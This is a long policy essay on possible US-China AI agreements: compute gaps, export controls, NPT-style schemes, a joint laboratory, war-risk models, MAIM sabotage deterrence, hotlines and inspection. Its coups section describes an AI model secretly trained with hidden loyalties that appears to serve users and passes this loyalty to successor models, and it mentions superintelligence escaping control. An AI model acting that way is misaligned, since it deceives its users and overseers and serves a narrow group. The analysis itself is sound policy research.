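China is well behind in compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag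 behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia.

Those figures exaggerate the gap, since Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Chinese firms can rent or smuggle some of them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects the ratio under two policies. In one, Washington makes deals that let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

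The effect of strict controls depends heavily on how well China's own chip factories do. If they struggle, strict controls would leave the United States with 17 times as much compute as China in 2030, compared with 5 times under the more permissive policy. If they do well, the figures are 5 and 3 times. Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's former head Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China towards self-reliance. If they are right, strict controls make it more likely that China's factories will do well, which is the less favourable case for Washington.

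Washington uses export controls to preserve the American lead over China in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the smaller this lead, the more likely China is to be able to use AI to hold the United States at risk. But a Chinese official could use the same argument to conclude that a larger lead puts China at greater risk. Export controls that reduce Washington's fear of dominance therefore increase Beijing's.

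It can also increase that fear in countries that are not party to the rivalry. The new licence requirement for the five additional countries exempts qualifying buyers with American parent companies, though exporters must report those sales. A Malaysian firm may therefore need a licence for chips that an American firm's data centre nearby can buy without one. Malaysians who worry about depending on American companies have little reason to welcome this.

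Fear of dominance therefore doesn't by itself justify a treaty. The leading country can restrict its rival with export controls, so it doesn't need a treaty that also limits itself unless it doubts the controls will work or worries about what a desperate rival might do. Countries that are behind, or that fear both superpowers, have a much stronger reason to want limits on everyone.

### Permanent second place

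Some Americans who want slower AI development hope to combine a limit at home with tighter controls on China. According to Rhodium Group, they reason that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors both talks with China and export controls.

In October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) that China has to get more out of the deal, because it would not accept an agreement that left it permanently in second place. They proposed that the United States "trade throttling for pacing", which means that it should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress and use the threat to get a deal that binds both countries.

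Whether this threat works depends on what China expects to happen without a deal. If negotiators offered to freeze the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about six to one, Chinese leaders who expected the gap to shrink to three to one by 2030 would do better by refusing. If they believed the United States could widen the gap to 17 to one, the freeze might appeal to them. But Rhodium gets 17 to one by assuming that Chinese chip production disappoints. A government that trusted its own factories would expect a gap of about five to one even under strict controls, so the threat would give it little reason to accept the freeze.

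The United States would also have to lift or relax the threatened measures once China agreed. Chinese leaders gain nothing by signing if they expect Washington to keep restricting China anyway. When Washington describes a new restriction as essential to national security, an offer to remove it becomes less believable.

Unlike a freeze, an equal cap could meet China's condition, because it would slow the United States first and leave China room to catch up. But the United States would have to accept eventual parity, and the deal Chris McGuire favours, with modest constraints on American capabilities, probably falls well short of that.

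### What the nuclear bargain offers

Nearly every country has accepted unequal terms by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognised the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promised not to acquire such weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, help in developing it, and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the five still have their weapons.

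Belfield uses this arrangement as a model for four AI institutions:

- Domestic regulation would require companies to assess the risks of a large training run before starting it, and eventually perhaps to get approval.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards, check compliance and, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, promote access to the technology.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members to export large quantities of the best AI chips to states that did not meet those standards.
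- A project led by the United States and its allies, with private companies as partners, would carry out the largest training runs.

The scheme depends on access to chips. States can't easily stockpile them, since each generation is soon out of date, and the supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. Many steps have only one to three companies, while each kind of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country could get chips by joining and accepting oversight, whereas an ordinary export control may give it no way to qualify.

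Belfield acknowledges that critics may see the chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, as unfairly dividing countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. The most important case is China, which could in principle earn access under the agreement. That makes the agreement less hostile than the current export controls. But Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is more likely, partly because of concerns about Chinese espionage. The offer to China would then be worth little, and the allied project would widen the gap that China fears.

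The nuclear comparison also fails because civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model. A country can get electricity from an inspected reactor without having a bomb, so the nuclear powers could share reactors and withhold weapons. But the AI skills that help a chemist or programmer can also help a weapons laboratory.

Governments could share the proceeds of AI instead. Belfield describes French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries. These might do a lot of good, but €500 million is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that frontier training may need, and a country that receives medicines or subsidised computing still depends on whoever controls the best models. Sharing on this scale gives poorer countries a reason to join a treaty, but it hardly reduces the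 risk of dominance.

### One laboratory for both superpowers

An earlier essay by Goldstein and Salib, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), proposed sharing the technology itself. They think AI disarmament is a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading country can give its rival a model and still use it, and the rival catches up immediately.

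A simple promise to share would not be credible, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore suggest merging two leading laboratories, one from each country, and giving the joint laboratory the best researchers and the largest supply of compute in the world. The United States and China would each get a version of every model adapted to its political system. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every other developer, each government would know it had the best AI available.

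They would also have to divide the compute used for running models roughly equally, which is the most demanding part of the plan. With holdings of 100 and 20, A would have to transfer 40 of its 100 units to B, as in the table, unless it lets B receive all the new chips until the two are level. A government that won't accept an equal ceiling, which only lets its rival catch up, seems unlikely to accept an equal division.

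The plan also depends on nobody having a better secret project. Those running a merged laboratory would know what its staff were doing, but each country would still have other engineers and data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose hardware and point out that states could use it to check that no frontier development was happening elsewhere. A joint laboratory may therefore need much of the same inspection as a cap, though the inspectors would be looking for rival projects and would not have to stop progress altogether.

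The joint laboratory could be worse for everyone else than a race between several companies. Two governments would control the world's most powerful technology, and other countries would have access only on their terms. If the fear is that any small group could gain lasting power, it applies to two superpowers acting together.

### Sharing with states and reaching attackers

A treaty that spreads AI widely also gives attackers more chances to get it. Each additional country that holds a dangerous model has employees who could sell it and computers that spies could hack. Publishing the weights would do most to prevent exclusive control, but anyone could then remove the safeguards. Sensible limits on release to prevent misuse therefore also help the leaders keep their advantage.

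Petrie and colleagues suggest easing this conflict through what they call controlled deployment. The developer would encrypt a model so that it ran only on particular sealed chips in another country. That country could use the model privately but couldn't copy its weights or switch off its safeguards, and the developer couldn't take the model back. This might give two rival governments equally good AI without making it available to terrorists.

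The arrangement would need extremely secure hardware. A state would have to tamper with a great many chips to evade a limit on large training runs, but Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might extract a model by breaking into a single device. Security that is good enough to maintain a balance of power may therefore be far too weak to prevent misuse.

The recipient would also have doubts, because the model would have been trained by the rival it feared. It could not inspect the weights or rule out a hidden flaw that would make the model fail in a war. It would probably accept such a model for its hospitals and universities long before it used one in its army. Controlled deployment therefore looks more promising for sharing economic benefits than for guaranteeing military equality.

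### Seizing power at home

Even a perfect balance between states would not protect people from their own leaders. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, a coup may no longer need their cooperation.

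Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey one person rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users, and the model might pass this loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or the leaders of one project could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

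Alignment does not protect against the first of these and may make it worse, because a robot soldier that reliably follows the president's orders is what a president planning a coup would want.

Davidson and colleagues mostly propose domestic rules for companies and governments. Developers should forbid their models to help with coups, including in government contracts, and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They should also strengthen security, disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute, and give several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Governments should require these measures and build enough expertise to oversee the companies. They should also ensure that official AI systems follow the law and don't serve one party, and armies should buy AI from more than one supplier. The report advises against merging frontier development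 into a single national project unless that is needed to reduce other risks, and any such project would need strong safeguards against takeover.

A compute cap is a poor substitute for these rules, because a president who already controls most of a country's permitted compute could still use it against the opposition. A cap would help if it took effect before AI could replace soldiers and officials, since someone plotting to seize power would still need their cooperation. That may be a good reason to delay such AI, but the delay would have to last until legislatures and courts had adopted the other safeguards.

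International inspection could help prevent a coup where domestic law might not. A leader planning one may control the police and ignore the courts, but would find it harder to hide a large AI project from foreign inspectors with a right to visit. A treaty that stopped the AI race could also weaken the excuse for secrecy and centralisation, because governments could no longer say they need a single national project to win it. Both benefits require verification, but not an extremely low cap.

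### Whether a pause would concentrate power

A treaty meant to prevent dominance could help produce it. MIRI's team concedes that its draft agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but thinks the risk is lower than on the current course. The size of the risk depends on what the treaty freezes, who enforces it and whether anyone is exempt.

A strict training cap could protect the companies that are already ahead. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a company could keep using a closed model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the threefold rate, competitors would need about four years to match it lawfully, or longer if the limits on research worked well.

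Drafters could avoid this by requiring the owners of such models to give competitors supervised access, or by banning the models' use, as Miotti's 2023 proposal would. An alignment pessimist doesn't need either clause if the existing models are safe, but someone worried about dominance has a strong reason to insist on one.

Exemptions are even more dangerous. If only an international agency or a few approved laboratories could develop advanced AI, whoever controlled them would have no competitors. Supervised laboratories allowed to exceed the cap might help forecast misuse, but they would give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Opening the laboratories to inspectors from rival states would reduce that risk but create more opportunities for theft.

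An enforcer without advanced AI of its own would have less power, because it could stop other people's computers but not command an army of AI systems. It could still abuse its position by shutting down one country's data centres while ignoring another's violations. Buterin's hardware pause would make such selective enforcement difficult, because its signatures would authorise all the machines or none. The two-country council in MIRI's draft protects the United States and China from each other but gives other members no vote.

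Even careful voting rules involve a trade-off. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which AI chips enforce the treaty's rules automatically, and states must approve any update to those rules. If every state has to agree, nobody can impose new restrictions on a minority. But a state that secretly found a way to disable the rules on its own chips could block the update that would fix the flaw, and become the only state free to build whatever it liked. If a large majority could approve updates, the others could fix the flaw, but that majority could also change the rules to suit itself.

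Enforcement also gives governments new powers at home. To police a strict cap, officials would need to know who owns even small groups of AI chips, and MIRI's draft would have them monitor researchers too. A government could use the same powers against journalists or a political opponent's campaign. A cap that applied only to very large data centres would need far less surveillance, and it would still cover the sites a state or firm would need for a commanding lead.

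## Stability: sudden shifts of power and the risk of war

A government that expects a rival to gain a commanding lead in AI may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This could happen even if every AI system on both sides is perfectly obedient and neither government wanted a war.

Agreements between enemies can reduce this danger without making either side weaker. In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: making war less likely, limiting its destruction if it happens, and reducing the cost of preparing for it. Fewer weapons don't always make war less likely. If two countries keep their bombers in the open, each can hope to destroy the other's in a surprise attack, and building shelters for the bombers may make both countries safer. By the same reasoning, a limit on AI helps prevent war if it makes governments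 less tempted to strike first.

### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. Governments may bluff about their strength, which leads others to misjudge it. They may also be unable to make believable promises. A rising state can offer its neighbour generous terms today, but nobody will be able to hold it to them once it is stronger. Robert Powell developed the point about promises in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), arguing that a large, rapid shift of power can cause a war even when neither side has misjudged the other.

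A simplified model in the spirit of Powell's, with invented numbers, illustrates why the speed of a shift in power matters. Two states dispute a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*, and whoever wins keeps the prize for good. War has a one-time cost of *c* for the declining state. With a discount factor of *d*, a benefit one period from now is worth *d* times as much as the same benefit today, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total.

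If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in this period is the whole prize. From then on, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting at its new, lower chance of winning. If that chance falls by *Δ* in one period, waiting is worth at most 1 + *d*[(*p* − *Δ*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*]. The declining state therefore attacks if

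*Δ* > ((1 − *d*)/*d*)(1 − *p* + (1 − *d*)*c*).

With *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 1, the limit is about 0.056. Attacking now is worth 5 to the declining state. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, waiting is worth at most 2.8, so it attacks. If its chance is about to fall only to 0.55, waiting can be worth 5.05, so the two sides can find a bargain. The limit rises as *p* falls, so they can also find bargains through five more drops of 0.05. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 therefore leads to war if it happens all at once, but need not if it happens in steps of 0.05.

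To keep the peace, the rising state has to give the declining state 95 percent of the prize during the first step. It can offer less at each later step, and once the shift is over the declining state gets only 20 percent. Slowing the shift therefore prevents war but not domination. This outcome might satisfy someone whose main fear is war, but not someone whose main fear is living under a rival's power.

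A believable promise would prevent an attack just as a slow decline would. If the rising state could bind itself to hand over slightly more than half the prize in every period, the declining state would have no reason to attack, even before a sudden fall to 0.3. The balance of power guarantees that Aarne and Petrie describe are meant to make such promises believable through hardware and inspection.

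### Speed limits and visibility

In the model, war comes from the sudden fall, not the final balance, and this supports a speed limit more than a permanent ceiling. A ceiling that froze the balance at 0.6 would also prevent war, but people would lose the benefits of more advanced AI for as long as it lasted.

A ceiling could also make a later shift of power more sudden. While it is in force, researchers may keep finding better methods and factories may keep making chips. If the treaty then collapsed, a state could use all the new methods and chips at once. Raising the ceiling in small steps on a published schedule would be safer than removing it in one step.

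A speed limit has to slow changes in the balance of power between states, which is not the same as slowing AI. If two rivals both doubled their compute every year, neither would gain on the other in compute. Catching up quickly can also be as dangerous as pulling ahead. American officials may feel their country is the declining one when Chinese chip factories improve, and Chinese officials may feel the same about theirs when an American laboratory announces a breakthrough.

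Better methods also let developers speed up without using more compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Forethought reported, a treaty would have to lower its compute cap by a third every year to hold developers to the equivalent of doubling their compute annually. A speed limit might therefore need a stricter compute rule than a fixed ceiling, at least while methods improve this fast.

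Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent global limit on the pace of AI development. It could prevent a sudden shift of power, since the leading country would probably reach the warning signs first. But that country would then have a strong reason to hide them, both to avoid the pause and to avoid alarming a rival that might attack.

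The declining state also has to be able to see how fast the balance is changing. Suppose it expects small steps but can't rule out a secret project that would cut its chance of winning by 0.3 in the next period. Using the same numbers as before, the table shows how likely the state must think the secret project is before it attacks.

| Expected fall per period | Chance of a secret jump that triggers an attack |
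|---|---|
| None (the balance is frozen) | Above 18.5% |
| 0.01 | Above 15.7% |
| 0.03 | Above 9.5% |
| 0.05 | Above 2.2% |

When the expected steps are close to the limit, even a small suspicion of cheating leads to war. Peace can hold despite more suspicion if the steps are smaller, but even a complete freeze fails if the declining state sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating. If inspections reduced that suspicion to 5 percent, steps of 0.03 would keep the peace. The stability rationale thus supports advance notice of large training runs, shared test results and registers of chips, all of which a treaty could require without setting a ceiling.

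### What the model leaves out

The example sets the cost of war at 1 and the value of the whole prize at 10, which fits a conventional war better than a nuclear one. If war cost the declining state more than 5, it would prefer to wait even when its chance of winning was about to halve, because it could take the prize for one more period and then give in. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so a nuclear-armed state has little reason to start one just to avoid losing influence.

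But the state that is falling behind might still attack, for two reasons. It might think that its rival's lead threatens its survival, which is worse than losing the prize. Or it might expect a limited attack on data centres to stay limited. The model doesn't include this second option, which makes attacking more tempting because the attacker could stop the shift of power without having to win a war.

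The model also treats each state as a single calculating person who knows the odds. Real leaders misjudge their rivals, listen to factions and have allies who may join in or hold them back. Some wars start by accident, and a speed limit would prevent those only insofar as it gave people more time to correct mistakes.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and it considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. However, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. States sometimes attack to prevent a shift of power, but mostly when the target is weak. China and the United States are both too strong for these precedents to encourage an attack on either.

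### How fast AI could change the balance

This matters for AI only if AI can shift military power quickly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to improve military capability extremely quickly and stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. If the gains were gradual, rivals could keep up by building their own systems or by adopting the technology as it spread, since a state need not be at the frontier to stay competitive. They could also see the danger early enough to interfere.

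The AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed that a software ability can go from absent to reliable within a few releases, even if spending on compute rises smoothly. If AI systems take over AI research, as Forethought expects, these jumps could get larger.

However, no state has had this kind of ability to itself for long, since the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to turn that lead into working military power before the others caught up, or greatly widen the lead.

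Removing a rival's nuclear deterrent in that time looks very difficult. The leader could try to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, build a missile shield, or disable the systems that carry launch orders. The first two need large numbers of sensors or interceptors, which take years to build, even with excellent designs. Hacking the launch-order systems could be much faster, but the attacker could hardly test the attack beforehand, and one overlooked backup might let the victim retaliate.

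The attacker would also need near-perfect results. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads. A shield that stopped 99 percent of them would let six through, though a successful first strike could leave far fewer to stop. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to win.

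A sudden and decisive shift therefore seems possible but unlikely within a few months, unless AI speeds up manufacturing as much as research. But a government decides whether to attack based on what it expects, and it may overestimate its rival's AI. When officials and company executives predict that the winner will dominate others, they make a preventive attack more likely, whether or not they are right. Visibility helps here too, because a frightened government can see that its rival's new model has not made submarines easier to find.

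### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a programme like the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before China does. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept two of these advocates' assumptions: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. They argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

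If the American project threatened to make China's deterrent useless, China would have good reason to stop it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a significant risk of such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might remain secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would be very hard to hide. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

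Better security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing much of the United States' lead. But China may then see military force as its only remaining option.

Katzke and Futerman add two further dangers. The winner might lose control of its superintelligence, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow the winner's own democracy. Given all three dangers, they think each state would prefer that nobody raced. This makes the race a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to cooperate if it expects its rival to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

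In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from cooperating and 1 + *q* from racing, so it should cooperate whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Even verification that is far from perfect could provide that much confidence.

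This reassuring result depends on the assumption that racing alone is nearly as bad as both sides racing. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the required confidence would rise to 50 percent. At 11, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough.

Obedient AI would raise that payoff. Solving alignment would remove the danger of losing control, and a leader who expected to command the superintelligence might not mind the concentration of power. Fear of war would then have to be the main restraint on the racers.

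Another of their examples shows the same problem. A state believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that a rival will build one. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it races. If racing also carried a 15 percent chance of ruinous war, a figure invented here for illustration, it would end in disaster 23.5 percent of the time, and the state would hold back. If engineers then solved alignment, the risk from racing would fall to 15 percent and the state would race again. Progress on alignment could therefore remove a reason for restraint while leaving the danger of war in place.

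Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against relying on a treaty in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* because he thought states could break out of one too easily and would be too tempted to do so. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rational state has no reason to break out while it trusts the other to comply. Whether that is true depends on how a government values a successful breakout, and governments may differ on that. In some cases in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader paused and the laggard raced to overtake it.

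Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer slow and cooperative development. They want a treaty to cover only frontier general-purpose systems, because an agreement on all AI would be infeasible. They suggest separate agreements on weapons such as autonomous drones. Their argument supports stopping a state from secretly rushing to build superintelligence much more clearly than it supports a low cap on everyone's training.

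### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can restrain each other without such a treaty. They describe a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

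Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the great powers' position. To make that position more stable, they suggest that states make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. In the model's terms, a rival that can reliably interrupt training can keep each shift of power small without anyone's consent.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a 2025 commentary, "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage". Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it must attack first, over an unfinished project that might be harmless, because it may be too late to act if it waits for proof.

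The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a related objection in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025). A state can count a rival's data centres more easily than it can detect a better algorithm, so it might miss the breakthrough that matters or bomb a large commercial project that threatened nobody. David Abecassis of MIRI wanted states to draw a clearer and earlier line. That would reduce mistakes, but an early line based on compute is close to a cap enforced by sabotage.

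Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI project might recover faster, because its staff could keep copies of the model elsewhere. Repeated sabotage could delay it for longer, but each attack would give the victim another reason to retaliate.

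Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025). The paper's best point is that states can sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves. States that can hack each other's data centres will consider doing so when frightened enough, and they would be safer if they had discussed the limits. MAIM describes the risk fairly convincingly, but its ability to keep the peace depends on governments reading each other correctly during a race in which both have reasons to hide what they are doing.

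MAIM therefore supports rules that make AI projects easier to see and attacks less likely to kill civilians. It gives much less support to treaty clauses that authorise strikes, like the "Protective Actions" in MIRI's draft. Such clauses may deter cheating, but they also give a state that has misread a rival's project a legal reason to bomb it. An alignment pessimist can accept that risk because the alternative might be extinction. Someone whose concern is war between states with obedient AI would need a much stronger reason to accept it.

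### The hotline and the human-control understanding

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold talks and on how armies should use AI, but not on any limit to its development. In September 2026, a few days before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

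The official texts that followed are short. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is worded almost identically but calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude as soon as possible a memorandum on crisis prevention and communication.

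According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. An AI channel could be useful even if every system obeyed its user. Suppose criminals in one country use an AI system to shut down hospitals in the other. The victims' government needs to know quickly whether the criminals' government ordered the attack, and a prompt denial with an offer of help could prevent retaliation.

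A hotline works only if somebody answers it and the caller believes the answer. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis had alarmed both governments. China has sometimes refused to talk when tension was high. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis starts. Regular exercises and reports of minor incidents would build that habit better than an unused hotline.

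Trump and Xi reached the understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. But he later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which might cover only the order to start a campaign.

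China's official summary of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is even vaguer. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the summary doesn't mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding extends the principle the two countries accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024 to other military decisions, but without an agreed public text it is hard to say how far.

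A rule requiring human approval may hold for nuclear launches without much enforcement, because no leader has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. In a battle between drone swarms, though, waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing. If the rule covered every military decision, countries would be most tempted to break it when the fighting was fastest.

Even full compliance would not settle what a person has to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation takes part in the decision but can hardly judge the recommendation. A more useful rule might set a minimum time for review, require a second person for the most serious decisions, or forbid connecting AI to certain weapons at all.

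Neither agreement slows a shift in power. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have begun to address accidents and misunderstandings, but Chinese officials have as much reason as before to fear a sudden American lead.

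Bessent expects the two sides to share good practice for evaluating advanced models before release. So far they have announced only an exchange of methods. If they also shared some of their test results, each would have a better idea of what the other's systems could do.

### What inspection gives away

Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying with an arms control deal may also help an enemy defeat it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors who could confirm that the country had disarmed could also reveal how weak it was and where to strike it. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough to confirm compliance and safe enough for the inspected state, both sides go on arming even though they would prefer a deal.

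Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have applied this idea to technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Katzke and Futerman summarise their results. Agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell military use from civilian use, and when the technology is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general does badly on both counts. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would do much better, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would depend on it yet.

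The companies most likely to build superintelligence also use their large data centres to train ordinary commercial models. An inspector may not be able to tell which kind a training run will produce without looking at the code, which is what the owner most wants to protect. Rules about the size of data centres and training runs avoid some of this difficulty, since inspectors can check size without learning as much about the model.

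| Rule | What the other side would need to see | What it might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast compute grows | Chip registers, factory output and large data centres | Which sites to attack |
| Notice of large training runs | Dates, amounts of compute and some test results | How advanced the developer's methods are |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Launch procedures and the software behind them | How to disable the deterrent |
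| Incident hotline | Whether the other government answers and shares evidence | Weaknesses in the systems involved |

The human-control rule is the least burdensome of these for AI developers and probably the hardest to verify. A state would have to open its nuclear command system to inspection by its enemy, and it could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Governments can describe their procedures to each other in general terms and train their officers to follow them, but a treaty could not provide the proof of compliance that it might provide for a limit on compute.

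Counting chips reveals less, but a register of every large data centre would still give a list of targets to a state planning sabotage. Satellites can already find most of the biggest sites, so listing those reveals little, but MIRI's draft would require listing thousands of small ones, which would reveal much more. A speed limit that covered only the largest sites would therefore be easier to accept, provided that a rival couldn't gain a sudden lead with the small ones.

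Katzke and Futerman suggest that states keep training clusters separate from the computers that run AI for their armed forces, so that inspectors could visit the training clusters without seeing the military systems. They concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less compute. Such advances could make inspections more intrusive and a sudden shift of power easier to hide.

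## National regulation and company commitments in place of a treaty

Governments that don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres could do without a treaty. Each would regulate the AI companies on its own territory, and the companies would add their own commitments.

Supporters of this approach can point out that almost every frontier model comes from the United States or China, so two good national laws would cover most of the danger, and other countries would have little to enforce. Most harm also happens where national authorities can enforce the law. An American prosecutor can charge an American hacker, and an Indian regulator can inspect an Indian DNA supplier, without asking another government. Legislators can also correct a national law faster than diplomats can correct a treaty. California's governor vetoed one bill on advanced AI in September 2024 and signed a quite different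 one a year later, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still has its 1968 text.

Legislatures can correct national laws quickly, which is a strong argument against putting technical details in a treaty but a weaker one against having a treaty. A law that is easy to correct is also easy to repeal, and a rival deciding whether to hold back wants some assurance that the law will last. The small number of host countries makes a treaty less necessary, but also easier to negotiate.

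### When one country's rules are enough

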